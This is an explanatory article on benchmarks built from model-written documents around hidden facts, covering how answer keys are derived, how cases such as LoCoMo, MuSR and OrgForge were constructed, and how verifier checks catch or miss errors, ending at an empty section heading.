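# Benchmarks built from model-written documents: how hidden facts are written up, checked by a second model, and where the method fails

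## What are these benchmarks, and why start from hidden facts?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence system can do and compare it with other systems. Many of these systems are language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to write and answer questions. Others are larger programs that contain a language model, such as an assistant that searches a company's files. The score is usually the share of questions on which the system's answer matches the answer key, the set of correct answers, so any error in the key makes the score less accurate.

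Some benchmarks test how well a system reads by asking it questions about documents that a language model wrote. Benchmark developers start with a set of structured facts, such as a table or timeline showing who was responsible for which task on which day, or which laboratory result replaced an earlier one. They work out the answer key from these facts. A language model then writes emails, stories or case files that contain the facts, and a second model or a program checks that a reader could recover them from the text. The facts are called hidden because the system being tested gets only the documents and the questions, not the original table or timeline.

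One problem these benchmarks address is contamination. Language models learn from text collected from the web, and published benchmarks are on the web too. If a model's training data included a question and its answer, the model may remember the answer, and then the score no longer measures the skill. Newly written documents about fictional people and companies cannot have been in an older model's training data.

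### Where the answer key comes from

Reading tests are usually built text-first, which means that test builders take existing documents, or have a model generate some, and then extract questions and answers from them. *CoverSynth* (2026), a recent method of this kind, generates questions that spread across the topics of an unannotated document collection. Earlier question sets for five such collections had left between 31% and 59% of the topic clusters untested. Text-first construction has the considerable advantage that it can work on genuine documents. But its answer key records how a person or a model read the text, so any misreading ends up in the key.

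Facts-first construction instead starts with the facts and produces the documents from them. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, gives a simple example with leases. A program fills a database with landlords, tenants, dates, rents and the clauses that each lease contains or lacks, then generates the leases from it. To find out how much rent a landlord is due in a given month, the program queries the database and adds up the figures, so nobody has to read a lease. Roig used templates with varied wording and deliberately kept language models out of the writing, citing evidence that smaller models are biased towards text they generated themselves.

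Most recent facts-first benchmarks accept that risk in exchange for more natural prose. In *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026), a program creates a timeline of facts about a fictional person, with the period when each one is true. A language model writes chat messages and emails from a list of each event's facts, and a verifier confirms that every planted fact is there. The program then fills in the questions and answers from the timeline.

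The case for starting from hidden facts is strongest when the text is long. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) simulate workplaces in which about twenty people exchange email over several months. They point out that if questions are hard because the evidence is scattered across months of email, anyone extracting the answers from that email faces the same difficulty as the system being tested. They therefore expand a short narrative into projects, tasks and finally daily diaries, and derive both the answers and the emails from the diaries. The pipeline produces each answer from only the few relevant diary entries, and the emails then add detail that should not alter any answer. *LongZero* (2026), which produces training material rather than a benchmark, also relies on the fact that a short specification is easier to check than the long text generated from it.

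How far the answer key can be trusted still depends on who or what sets the facts. In WinSyn, language models write both the diaries and the emails. In *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026), ordinary code builds the whole case, including which piece of evidence supports which conclusion, and computes every answer before a model writes any of the case file. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) divides the work between code and model in the same way. Flynt then compared the finished system with chains of models that write each document from an earlier one. In those chains, an invented fact was carried unchanged from document to document, and no later step corrected it.

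Some benchmarks mix the two approaches. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* from about 500,000 documents of an imaginary company, which they generated from a common plan of its staff and projects, much as in facts-first work. But only 40 of the 500 questions rest on structures they planted in advance, such as pairs of near-identical documents that differ in specific facts. For the other 460, a model read or searched existing documents and wrote questions about them.

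### The LoCoMo audit

The best-documented faulty answer key comes from LoCoMo, another mixed case. LoCoMo is a set of ten long synthetic conversations that developers use to test agent memory, an AI assistant's ability to retain information from one session to the next. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, gave each of two simulated speakers a personality and a dated chain of up to 25 life events, and had a language model write their conversations from these. Human annotators then edited nearly 15% of the turns and removed or replaced about 19% of the images the speakers shared. LoCoMo's event-summary task is facts-first because it uses the chain of events as its answer key. The question-answering task is not, because its answers come from the finished conversations, in the original words where possible.

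That task has 1,986 questions. The correct response to 446 of them is to decline to answer. Evaluators commonly leave these out, so most comparisons use the remaining 1,540. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, found that 444 of the 446 have an empty entry in the answer key, and that a scoring script in circulation counts any response to an empty entry as wrong, even a correct refusal.

In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs checked those 1,540 questions and found 99 wrong answers in the key, or 6.4%, so a system that made no mistakes would score about 93.6%. In one, the key has "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only the words "this beauty" and a caption about a red sports car. The car's model name was in a stock-photo search string that no tested system receives. In another, a speaker mentions "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the date of the Sunday. Another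 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

The audit also covered the judge, the model that decides whether a system's answer agrees with the key. Maharana and colleagues had scored answers by the words they shared with the key, but later evaluations used a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, as the judge. Penfield Labs generated deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions and submitted them under the same instructions. The judge accepted 62.81% of the answers that stayed on the right topic but got none of the details. It caught about 89% of definite errors, such as a wrong name or date. The weakness therefore favours systems that find the right conversation but answer vaguely.

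Penfield works on its own memory project and has an interest in showing that the existing tests are poor. But it published all 99 errors along with its scripts, so anyone can check them, and Spencer notes that an open complaint on LoCoMo's repository supports the finding. Other benchmarks have errors too. The audit cites an average error rate of 3.3% in ten major machine-learning test sets, and Stanford University (2025) described a benchmark with the correct answer "$5" whose grading rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". With an error rate of 6.4% on LoCoMo, a lead of two or three points is too small to read much into, especially since a system that keeps track of speakers and dates loses marks on the faulty questions. Developers still use the benchmark, and *ContextFact* (2026), from November, reports results on the same 1,540 questions.

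A facts-first answer key would probably have avoided the errors about dates and speakers, since a program that stores the date of an event and the name of the person does not miscount days or confuse two people. The Ferrari error, where the answer sat in a background record and never reached the text, is a greater risk for a facts-first benchmark than for a text-first one, because a facts-first benchmark takes all of its answers from a background record. Every document therefore needs a check. Starting from facts helps with judging only indirectly, because answers from a database tend to be names, dates and amounts, which a program can compare exactly. Roig scores them that way, but Moharir and colleagues still need two model judges for the questions that call for a free-form answer.

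### Why authors choose the method

Model-written documents provide reliable answer keys, but people who build search tools for companies have a more pressing reason to use them, which is that the real material is private. Sutradhar and colleagues write that real company archives are rarely open to research because of confidentiality and legal compliance. The public substitutes are limited. Flynt mentions the Enron emails, which are two decades old and come from a highly unusual company, and a later collection that has email but no support tickets or financial records. Maharana and colleagues give a similar reason for generating personal conversations, since collecting months of real ones raises legal as well as practical difficulties.

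It is harder to say how well an invented archive stands in for a real one. Sun and colleagues compared theirs with documents from their own company, using a score for how similar two documents are in meaning. Documents were as similar to their ten nearest neighbours in the invented archive as in the real one (0.83 in both, against 0.69 for a collection of web pages), but documents on unrelated topics were more alike in the invented archive (0.50) than in the real one (0.36). They attribute this difference to the model's difficulty in producing the off-topic clutter that real companies accumulate.

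A second reason is that authors can make a new test whenever they need one. Roig can change the random seed, the number that starts off a program's random choices, to get new leases, questions and an answer key with the same structure. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compares generated stories with murder mysteries that people had written for a puzzle website. Once models can solve the human-written mysteries, collecting more is slow and expensive, whereas a generator can produce longer stories with harder reasoning. This protects against contamination only as long as someone keeps regenerating the test, because model-written documents that have been on the web for two years are as open to memorisation as any others.

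Writing the documents also lets benchmark designers control difficulty. In *LongZero*, difficulty depends on the length of the text, the number of facts the reader must combine and the number of similar-looking distractions around them, all of which its designers can set. Moharir and colleagues use this control to diagnose why models fail. Their case files are 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and some questions require a chain of evidence with 3 to 10 steps. When they gave models the underlying map of the evidence instead of the narrative, accuracy on these questions was 100% at 3 to 4 steps and 50% at 10. Systems that had to work from the narrative stayed near zero regardless of the number of steps. The comparison separates failures to find the evidence from failures to reason from it, and it isn't possible with a document that wasn't written for the benchmark,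 because nobody has a true map of the evidence in it.

Lower cost is the reason for starting from hidden facts that needs the most qualification. Annotators no longer have to read every document, but much of the labour moves to designing the pipeline. Unlike Roig's template documents, which are nearly free, model-written documents can be expensive. Sun and colleagues found it prohibitively expensive to generate every document with full knowledge of the others, so they did this for a core set and generated most documents with much less context. In a trial of 100 documents for which the model saw only a description of the company, over 40% had a near-duplicate, so the team had to add a detailed scheme of topics to prevent this. Sutradhar and colleagues report substantial effort on checks and repairs, because even the best models made errors such as describing a project using events that had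 not yet happened.

### From templates to simulated companies

Researchers were building tests from known facts before the models that now write them existed. bAbI (2016), CLUTRR (2019) and RuleTakers (2020) tested reasoning on short artificial texts, and conventional rule-based programs could solve many of these tests. In 2023, Sprague and colleagues moved to free prose, using GPT-4 to write mysteries of about a thousand words around hidden facts. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) extended the approach to whole collections of documents in which known insights recur. By 2026, the method was mainly used to test three things: search over company documents (Sutradhar and colleagues), agent memory (Spencer), and reasoning over very long texts (RECON).

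The same three roles recur across these uses. The generator is the language model that writes the documents. The verifier, a second model or a program, checks each document before it enters the benchmark, and the authors rewrite or drop those that fail. The tested model receives the finished documents and the questions, and is scored on its answers. Some benchmarks also use a judge to mark those answers.

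The score can be wrong in two ways. The answer key may not match the text because the generator left out a fact, changed it or added something that contradicts it, and a model that reads carefully then loses marks. Or the key may be right, but the tested model may gain marks without working the answer out from the text, for instance because it already knew the answer or the wording gave it away.

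## How are hidden facts turned into documents?

Facts-first benchmarks differ in subject and size, but most are built in similar stages. After the facts are sampled, a program decides which facts go in which document, and a model is then prompted to write the documents. The authors may then add irrelevant or misleading material. They take the questions from the facts, never from the finished text.

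### A worked example: one outage, five facts

Suppose a benchmark tests how well models read a company's internal reports, and one report describes a night when customers could not pay. In this invented example, a program picks a value for each of five facts from lists and ranges that the authors have prepared:

| Hidden fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Start of the outage | 02:14 |
| End of the outage | 04:05 |
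| Cause | Expired security certificate |
| Engineer who fixed it | Priya Nair |
| Customers affected | 312 |

The question is how long the outage lasted. The table does not contain the answer, but the program subtracts the start time from the end time to get 1 hour 51 minutes. This goes into the answer key before the report is written. Even this small case needs sampling rules. The outage has to end after it starts, and one that runs past midnight needs dates as well as times.

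The program then assigns the facts to documents. Here all five go into one report. For a harder question, the program could put the start time in an automatic alert and the end time in a message between colleagues, so that a tested model would have to find both. The program records the assignment, so the authors can later tell whether a model missed the right document or found it and misread it.

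The generator gets a prompt such as this:

> Write an internal report of about 100 words on an overnight outage of a payment service. Include all of these facts and do not change them. The outage began at 02:14. It ended at 04:05. The cause was an expired security certificate. Priya Nair fixed it. The outage affected 312 customers. Do not say how long the outage lasted. You may add background detail, but no other start time, end time, cause or number of customers.

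It might write this in return:

> Card payments began to fail at 02:14, and the first complaint reached the support desk a few minutes later. Priya Nair, the engineer on call, suspected the database and restarted it at 02:50, but that didn't help. She then noticed that the payment server's security certificate had expired. She installed a new one, and the outage ended at 04:05. 312 customers had at least one payment fail. The team will meet on Thursday to discuss automatic renewal.

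The report contains all five facts and leaves out the duration. The generator also invented details, including the failed restart at 02:50. Such details make the report sound natural, and this one gives a careless reader a wrong time to subtract. But the wording can vary only a little. If the report had "shortly after four" instead of 04:05, nobody could work out the exact duration. If it mentioned that some payments kept failing until 04:30, a careful reader could reasonably give a longer duration than the one in the key. The verifier is meant to catch such errors.

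The authors can now surround the report with other documents. Some are noise, such as a notice about parking. Others are distractors, which look relevant but should not change the answer, such as a report on a shorter outage the week before. This distractor adds a second outage to the collection, so the question has to identify the outage by date, and the date has to become a sixth hidden fact.

Finally, the program fills in question templates from the table: how long the outage lasted, who fixed it, how many customers it affected. Someone who wrote questions from the report instead might ask when Nair restarted the database. The report gives the time as 02:50, but the generator invented that detail. It isn't in the table, and another document about the same night could easily give a different time.

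Sun and colleagues, who wrote most of their questions from finished documents, faced a related problem. In a collection of 500,000 documents, an unrelated document may answer a question as well as the one it was written from, or better. They ran three search systems on the questions, had model judges assess the retrieved documents, and discarded any question whose list of correct documents needed correcting. They still treat their answer key as provisional and plan to revise it.

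### How MuSR builds a mystery

The outage question takes one subtraction, whereas the problems in MuSR take about ten steps of reasoning, many of which depend on common sense the story doesn't state. Sprague and colleagues therefore added a stage between the facts and the prose. Their benchmark has 756 problems: 250 murder mysteries, 256 stories in which people move objects around, and 250 in which the reader must assign people to tasks.

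Each problem starts from a set of facts, F, and a question, q. The one requirement is that some program, Φ, can compute the answer, a, from them:

Φ(F, q) = a

In the outage example, F is the table and Φ is the subtraction. A murder mystery has two suspects, and the program makes one of them the murderer at random. F then contains the facts that the murderer had the means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets only two of these, which the program also picks at random, plus a "suspicious fact" with no bearing on the case, such as a link to a gang. Φ selects the suspect who has all three.

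The other two kinds of problem need different programs. In the stories about objects, the question is where a certain person would look for an item. F lists every move and who saw it, and each bystander has a one-in-three chance of seeing a given move. Φ returns the last place that person saw the item moved to, or its original place if they saw no move. The assignment problems have three people and two tasks. F contains a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each person's skill at each task, and a score for how well each pair works together. Φ adds up the scores for every possible assignment and chooses the highest. The best assignment has to win by at least two points, which leaves some room for readers who judge a person's skill slightly differently.

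The pipeline also collects a set of additional facts, G, from prepared lists or a language model. These facts do not affect the answer and are included to make the stories differ from each other.

**Reasoning trees.** A story that contained the sentence "Mackenzie had the means" would be too easy, so GPT-4 breaks each fact in F down into a reasoning tree. The fact sits at the top, above statements that together imply it. GPT-4 can break these statements down in the same way until the tree reaches a chosen depth. At each step it writes two facts about the story and one piece of common sense. The story must include the facts at the bottom of the tree but leave out the common sense, which the reader has to supply. In one published mystery, the murder weapon is a nunchaku, and security cameras show Mackenzie buying nunchaku a week before the murder. The word "means" never appears, so the reader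 has to infer from the purchase that Mackenzie had them. Sprague and colleagues found that trees one or two levels deep worked best, because GPT-4 often failed to write facts rich enough to break down further.

**Tree validators** are small programs that check each step of the tree before any story is written. Most search for keywords and reject a step if it gives away what the reader should infer. In the murder mysteries, for instance, the word "motive" may not appear in the lower levels of the tree. GPT-4 can retry a rejected step up to three times. If it still fails, the program cuts the branch there, and the statement above it goes into the story unchanged. The problem then takes fewer steps to solve but still has an answer.

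When GPT-4 got all the facts in one prompt, it tended to write something closer to a summary and leave some out. The pipeline therefore groups the facts by possible answer, which in a mystery means by suspect. GPT-4 writes a chapter from each group, and the program joins the chapters. For some kinds of story, another prompt smooths the joined text.

The formula Φ(F, q) = a ensures only that the answer follows from the facts in F. The reader sees only facts from the bottom of the trees, and nothing but GPT-4's reasoning connects these to F. When Sprague and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5 write 50 mysteries, its trees often contained bad reasoning that the validators, which search for keywords, could not detect. In one tree, the conclusion that two people were alone in the kitchen at the time of the murder rests on one of them having life insurance and the other being a police officer. Two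 open models of the time, Llama 2 and Mixtral, could not follow the instructions well enough to build the trees at all.

### Do the extra steps help?

Sprague and colleagues tested their pipeline with an ablation, removing parts of it to find out what each contributes. They generated 25 murder mysteries with each version. GPT-4 then tried to solve the mysteries and measured fact recall, the share of facts at the bottom of the trees that a reader could recover from the story.

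| Version of the pipeline | Fact recall | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trees, with the story written in one go | 67% | 60% |
| With chapters | 93% | 60% |
| With chapters and tree validators | 95% | 84% |

(They give the first recall figure as 62% in their discussion and 67% in their table of results.)

The authors mostly read low accuracy as a sign that the mysteries were ambiguous or had no solution, rather than that they were hard, since the facts were meant to settle the matter. Writing in chapters more than doubled the length of the stories and restored most of the missing facts, but GPT-4 solved no more of them. Adding validators barely changed fact recall but raised accuracy by 24 points, so missing facts were probably not the main reason the earlier mysteries failed. A more likely reason is that without validators, GPT-4 could mention a motive while explaining an innocent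 suspect's opportunity, which would leave two suspects with all three marks of guilt. The ablation does not test this directly, and with 25 stories per version, 24 points is only six mysteries.

In the stories about moving objects, accuracy fell instead, from 78% to 65% with chapters and to 58% with validators, while recall stayed between 82% and 87%. Either the stories became harder in the way the authors intended or they became less clear, and a model's score is not enough to tell which.

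People can partly check whether the full pipeline works by solving the finished problems. Four of the benchmark's authors and three students who had not seen it before answered 108 problems, with three people on each. The majority vote matched the answer key on 94.1% of the murder mysteries, 95% of the object stories and 100% of the team assignments. Individual annotators averaged between 90% and 95%, and the best of them was one of the students. This is much better evidence than the ablation that the full pipeline works, because solving a finished problem tests every step from the facts to the prose at once. It also suggests that the object stories were hard for GPT-4 rather than broken. However, the sample includes only 34 mysteries, and the majority got two of them wrong, so the true share of faulty mysteries could be several times higher or close to zero. The annotators also had written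 instructions on how to solve each kind of problem, including the rule about means, motive and opportunity.

### Keeping large collections consistent

Each MuSR story is independent of the others. When a benchmark needs thousands of documents about one company, the generator cannot read all the earlier ones before writing the next, so two documents may contradict or repeat each other even if each is faithful to its own facts.

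Repetition was the more immediate problem for Sun and colleagues. In their trial, the rate of near-duplicates was over 40%. It varied with the writing model and its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, but repetition appeared every time. Without closer guidance, the models kept returning to the same few themes.

Their solution is to plan the company before writing about it. People and a language model together prepare five things, which the authors call scaffolding:

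- a description of the company, its products and its finances
- a list of its main initiatives
- a staff directory with roles and reporting lines
- a folder structure for each of nine sources, such as Slack, Gmail and GitHub
- notes in the folders on what a document there should contain and look like.

The initiatives break down into projects of about 100 documents, and each project has a list of the documents to write and the staff involved. When the generator writes a document, it has the company description, the list of the project's other documents and a tool for opening those already written. For some questions, the team starts from the question instead. The generator works on a group of 4 to 10 documents with all of them in view, and spreads the facts so that no single document contains the full answer. This is the closest EnterpriseRAG-Bench comes to the outage example.

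Most of the collection is written much less carefully. For each source, a model divides the subject matter into topics and subtopics until none has more than 500 documents. The generator then sees the file names of the other documents in the same subtopic, which reduces repetition but does little for consistency. It has no access to the staff directory at this stage, so many of these documents mention employees who do not exist elsewhere in the company. Sun and colleagues accept this because they take their questions about people, and those that span several documents, from the carefully written part. The rest of the collection has no reliable facts on which to base such questions.

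**Simulating the company.** Flynt's OrgForge gets consistency from a simulation instead of a plan. It runs an imaginary company day by day. Each morning, language models acting as department heads propose events, and a program accepts or rejects them according to fixed rules. For example, everyone involved must exist, and nobody may hold a celebration while the company's systems are in poor health. The program then writes each event to a permanent log. A model writes the related messages, tickets and reports only after the program has fixed the facts, and its prompt contains the exact facts to include. A 60-day run with 41 employees at the start produced 4,788 documents.

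In one of Flynt's examples, the question is why a customer's invoice includes a $200 credit. In the log, a database failure begins on the morning of day 8 and ends 62.3 hours later, late on day 10. The failure touches three calendar days and the contract allows one, so two days are in breach. The customer pays $5,000 a month and gets 2% back for each day in breach, so the credit is $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200. The program computes all of this without reading any prose. A tested model has to work it out from several documents, because the amount is in the invoice, the cause is in the engineers' report, and neither document gives both.

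The simulation also allows questions about things that did not happen. Customers in OrgForge send emails only when the simulation gives them a reason to, such as a failure in a component they use. If a customer did not write, the log shows that the generator did not leave out an email by mistake. The question of which customers affected by an outage never contacted support therefore has a definite answer. In a collection that a model wrote freely, an email could just as well be missing because the model left it out.

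Because the log is kept separate from the prose, the two can disagree. In Flynt, the program reads decisions from structured fields and ignores the prose around them. If a model writes a friendly code review but enters "changes requested" in the verdict field, the simulated company requests changes. This keeps the log correct, but the friendly review stays in the collection and may mislead a tested model that cannot see the field.

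Flynt's measurements suggest that such mismatches are rare. OrgForge scored 0.996 out of 1 for how well its documents match the recorded facts, while models that wrote the same kinds of document from a short description of the incident scored about 0.54. The comparison covers ten incidents, and Flynt scored OrgForge against its event log but the models against the description, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

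Running OrgForge again with the same settings and random seed reproduces the major events, but the wording and some of the daily activity change. Flynt therefore requires every question to be answerable from the events that stay the same. A new set of documents can then replace the old one without changing the answer key.

Sutradhar and colleagues start each WinSyn collection from a short account of what happened, which can be a real document. Two of the four collections started from a post on the engineering blog of Stripe, a payments company, and the release notes for Microsoft's code editor. Sutradhar and colleagues also considered letting simulated employees pursue their goals freely, but decided against it because such a simulation tends to drift off course, and at the end nobody knows the answers to the questions.

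From this account, a model creates a staff of 20 to 25 people and 5 to 10 projects, each with 5 to 10 tasks. Generating all the projects at once produced a single phase of work with no clear structure, so the pipeline generates the opening project first, then the middle ones, then the last. Each task has a list of its required outputs and the later tasks that need them. A program can compare these lists to find a task that depends on something no task produces.

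WinSyn's hidden facts are daily diaries with an entry for every task on every working day, recording what each person did, what held them up and who solved the problem. Before producing any email, the pipeline freezes the answers to the questions that employees will ask later. The generator's prompt for each day's emails includes the relevant questions and answers, which limit what the generator may add. For instance, it can invent a worry about a deadline but not a different owner for the task.

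In WinSyn, unlike in the outage example, a model writes the answers, because no formula can answer a question such as "What should I focus on at work today?" A second model compares the answers with the diaries and rejects or repairs those that the diaries do not support. This allows much more realistic questions than MuSR or the outage example, but makes the answer key less certain. The collections are also small, with 127 to 181 emails and 22 to 28 questions each. It is not known whether the method would remain consistent over an archive of thousands of emails.

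### Adding distractors and noise

Real document collections are harder to search because some of their documents are irrelevant or wrong. Benchmark writers need to add similar documents, and it is difficult to do so without changing any answers.

Sutradhar and colleagues add distracting messages last, after the answers are final. Some are routine, such as out-of-office replies and notices about social events. Others contain mistakes that a later message corrects. In the outage example, one message might say that payments were back at 03:40, and the next that they had failed again and recovered only at 04:05. A third kind comes from other teams with similar vocabulary, so that a search for the "Reporting Dashboard" also turns up "Dashboard 2.0". The pipeline accepts routine messages automatically, since they contain no claims about the projects. For the other kinds, a model checks that the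 original answer still holds.

Sun and colleagues focus on disorganized filing. They move 5% of the documents to random folders within the same source and have a model move another 3% to plausible but wrong folders, which is closer to how people misfile things. They also make copies of some documents with specific facts changed, and later use these for questions in which a newer document overrides an older one. These copies are the riskiest form of clutter because they are deliberately false. The pipeline has to keep track of each pair, or a question about the original could have two defensible answers.

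### Writing without a language model

These precautions are needed because the generator may not write what it should. Roig's RIKER, a benchmark of leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, avoids this problem by using templates instead of a generator. A template is a prewritten text with gaps, which a program fills with the facts. One for the outage might read "The service failed at [start] and recovered at [end]." As long as the program works, every document contains exactly the facts it should, so no second model needs to check it.

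Roig's program varies the documents it produces from templates by changing the style from formal to casual, reordering the sections, and including or omitting optional clauses. It keeps the documents consistent with each other by drawing people and companies from shared lists, so the agent who closes a lease also appears in the sales report about it, and may have a staff evaluation too. Names that the program leaves unused are also useful, because a question about one of them has no answer in the documents, and a tested model that gives a specific answer must have made it up.

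Because the documents cost almost nothing, Roig could check whether the results depended on the particular set. He generated four collections with the same settings but different people, dates and figures, and ran four models on each. Across the four collections, scores varied by 1.5 points for the two best models and by 6.1 for the weakest. The ranking stayed the same except that the top two models, which were nearly tied, traded places. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) then used the same approach to test 35 models on a total of 172 billion tokens. At that scale, having people or a model check the documents and mark the answers would have been very expensive.

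Roig's argument about bias is less persuasive because the research he cites found the problem only in smaller models. Benchmark authors generally use the most capable generator they can afford. The better argument for templates is that they cannot leave out or alter a fact.

Documents made from templates lack most of what makes reading difficult. Roig acknowledges that his documents don't have the inconsistent formatting, contradictions, specialist jargon and scanning errors of real archives, though he says a program could add these. He also warns that a template system with too little variety offers little or no protection against memorisation. A more basic limitation is that templates usually state their facts outright. A reader may have to work out a lease's length from two dates, but the lease requires no inference like concluding from security camera footage of a purchase that a man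 had the means to kill.

In 2023, Sprague and colleagues tested SymbolicToM, a system that tracks what each character in a story knows, on MuSR's stories about moving objects. SymbolicToM was designed for a similar test with templated sentences. On MuSR it scored 23.8%, slightly below the 24.6% expected from random guessing, while GPT-4 reached 60.9%. SymbolicToM did badly mainly because it could no longer pick out the important people and objects, since an action that takes one sentence in a template can extend over several paragraphs in a story. Skill at reading templates may therefore be a poor predictor of skill at reading prose. Roig claims that a system that cannot find facts in RIKER's documents will also fail on real ones, but he does not claim that success on RIKER guarantees success on real documents.

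A collection can mix documents produced by code with documents written by models. In OrgForge, ordinary code produces the invoices and monitoring data, which look much the same in a real company. Language models write the emails, meeting transcripts and chat messages, so only those documents can misstate a fact.

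## How does a second model check the documents?

Verifiers differ mainly in what they are given. Some receive the fact and only have to confirm that the text contains it, while others have to find it without being told what it is. The two methods miss different faults. The outage report is short enough to try each kind of check on.

### Four checks on the outage report

The simplest check is exact matching, which needs no model. A program searches the report for each value in the table. It finds "02:14", "04:05", "Priya Nair" and "312", but not "expired security certificate", because the report's wording is "security certificate had expired", so it rejects a faithful report.

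A program can avoid some of these false rejects by normalising the text, which means converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form before comparing them. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a privacy test. The tested model has a document about its user and talks to an outside system that tries to extract private details. Every detail has to be in the document, or the model would get credit for protecting something it never had. The matching program ignores capitals, spacing and punctuation, and recognises the same date, phone number or sum of money in several formats. If a long phrase doesn't match, the program can look for its separate words in the right order.

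The program can still reject a document over a small grammatical change. In one report about a security incident, it found all nine private values and four of the five that the model was allowed to share. The fifth was "requires manual review", but the report had "requiring manual review", so the program rejected the report. Zheng and colleagues mention a language model as a fallback for paraphrases, but this report was still rejected. Rejected documents go back to a generator with an instruction to include every missing value exactly as written. Only 23 samples still failed after that, and the finished benchmark has 7,852. The repair works but makes the prose stiffer, which matters little for names and numbers but more for phrases.

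Exact matching also ignores meaning. Suppose the generator confused two times and wrote that Nair restarted the database at 04:05 and that payments came back at 02:50. Every value from the table would still be in the report, so exact matching would miss the error. In *StructText*, Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues (2025) turn rows of tables into short reports, and they acknowledge that their number check has this limitation. It tests only whether the right numbers occur, so it would pass a report that swapped a company's assets and liabilities.

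A presence check uses a language model instead. The verifier gets the report and a fact, such as "The outage ended at 04:05", and decides whether the report contains it. It can accept the reworded certificate and reject the swapped times. But it checks only for the facts it is given. If the report added that some payments kept failing until 04:30, the verifier could reasonably still answer yes, because the original end time would still be there.

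In blind recovery, the verifier gets the report and an empty form with fields for the start, end, cause, engineer and number of customers. The pipeline then compares the completed form with the table. If the report had "shortly after four", the verifier could not fill in 04:05. It may also detect the conflict over 04:30, because it must enter a single end time. However, the verifier can misread a faithful report, and comparing the form with the table raises the same wording problems as exact matching.

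In an answerability check, the verifier gets the report and the benchmark question, but not the table or the answer. If it does not answer 1 hour 51 minutes, something is wrong with the report, the question or the verifier. This check is the closest to what the tested model will have to do, and it tests the question as well as the document. But it covers only the facts the question uses. If the generator wrote 321 customers instead of 312, or made both times ten minutes later, the duration would still be correct.

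The table gives the result to expect from each check on six versions of the report, assuming that the verifier reads competently.

| Version of the report | Exact matching | Presence check | Blind recovery | Answerability check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, with the cause reworded | Wrongly fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Shortly after four" instead of 04:05 | Fails | May pass | Fails | Fails |
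| Restart at 04:05, recovery at 02:50 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Some payments still failing until 04:30 | Passes | Passes | May fail | May fail |
| 321 customers instead of 312 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| States the duration outright | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the last version, the generator gave away the answer, against its instructions. The facts are all correct, so a fact check won't reject it. The pipeline needs a separate check for giveaways, such as MuSR's search for forbidden words.

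### Why a verifier that sees the fact is more lenient

The presence check may pass "shortly after four" because the verifier is given the time, 04:05, and only has to judge whether the phrase fits it. The tested model has to work out the exact time from the phrase, which is impossible. A presence check therefore shows that the text agrees with the fact, but not that a reader could learn the fact from it.

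*Summary of a Haystack* provides some indirect evidence of this leniency, because it uses the same kind of question to score answers. A judge receives a fact and a tested model's summary and decides whether the summary covers the fact. As judges, three leading models of 2024 overestimated coverage by about 5 points on average compared with human annotators. Every judge saw the fact, so the comparison can't show that seeing it caused the overestimate.

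### The round trip

Blind recovery and answerability checks both follow a pattern that researchers first used to produce training questions. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, wanted millions of questions and answers about ordinary text without paying people to write them. They trained three models, one for each of the first three steps:

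1. Pick a possible answer from a passage. In their example, the passage is about Boston playing in the first modern World Series, and the answer is "1903".
2. Write a question that has this answer, with both the passage and the answer in view: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. Answer the question from the passage, without seeing the original answer.
4. Keep the question if the two answers match.

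They called this round-trip consistency and took the idea from machine translation, where researchers had improved systems by using both directions together. In a facts-first benchmark, the round trip goes from the facts to the document, then from the document back to the facts or to an answer. A presence check has no return trip, because the verifier is given the fact.

Two matching answers can both be wrong. In a small sample that Alberti and colleagues inspected by hand, only 39% of the 46 items that had passed the filter were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. Models trained on the filtered questions still did better than models trained without the filter. But a benchmark needs more accurate data than training does, because training can work with data that is mostly noise. Models in 2019 were far worse at reading comprehension than current ones, so the size of the error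 is only of historical interest.

Matching answers are stronger evidence that an answer is correct if the second model does not share the first model's mistakes. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a different and preferably stronger model for the check. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) instead has GPT-4 write a question and answer, then answer the question again without seeing its first answer. This removes careless slips, which GPT-4 is unlikely to repeat, but if GPT-4 consistently misreads a passage, the two answers will match and the error will remain.

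Facts-first benchmarks are less exposed to this problem, because their answer key usually comes from a program. But the generator and verifier can still share habits in how they use and interpret phrases. Suppose the hidden fact is a meeting on Friday 12 June, and the generator writes "next Friday" in a document dated Wednesday 10 June. If the same model checks the document, it will probably read this as 12 June, but another reader may take it to mean the 19th. The document then passes, and some tested models lose marks for reasonably answering the 19th.

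Many recent pipelines separate the two roles for this reason. In *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which tests whether models admit that they lack an answer, one company's model writes questions about the game Minecraft and another company's model checks them, "so that no model judges its own questions". An answerable question passes only if the passages that a search returns contain the answer and the short scene that introduces the question does not reveal it. For an unanswerable question, the checking model confirms that passages from before a cut-off date neither contain the new fact nor answer the question.

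Thakur and colleagues then read all the unanswerable questions themselves. They found none that the older passages answered, which is good evidence that the verifier worked. But they dropped 21 that made no sense, such as questions about steel items, which the game doesn't have. The conditions for passing did not require a question to make sense, and a separate verifier helps only with the faults it is told to look for.

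### Writing text is easier than extracting facts

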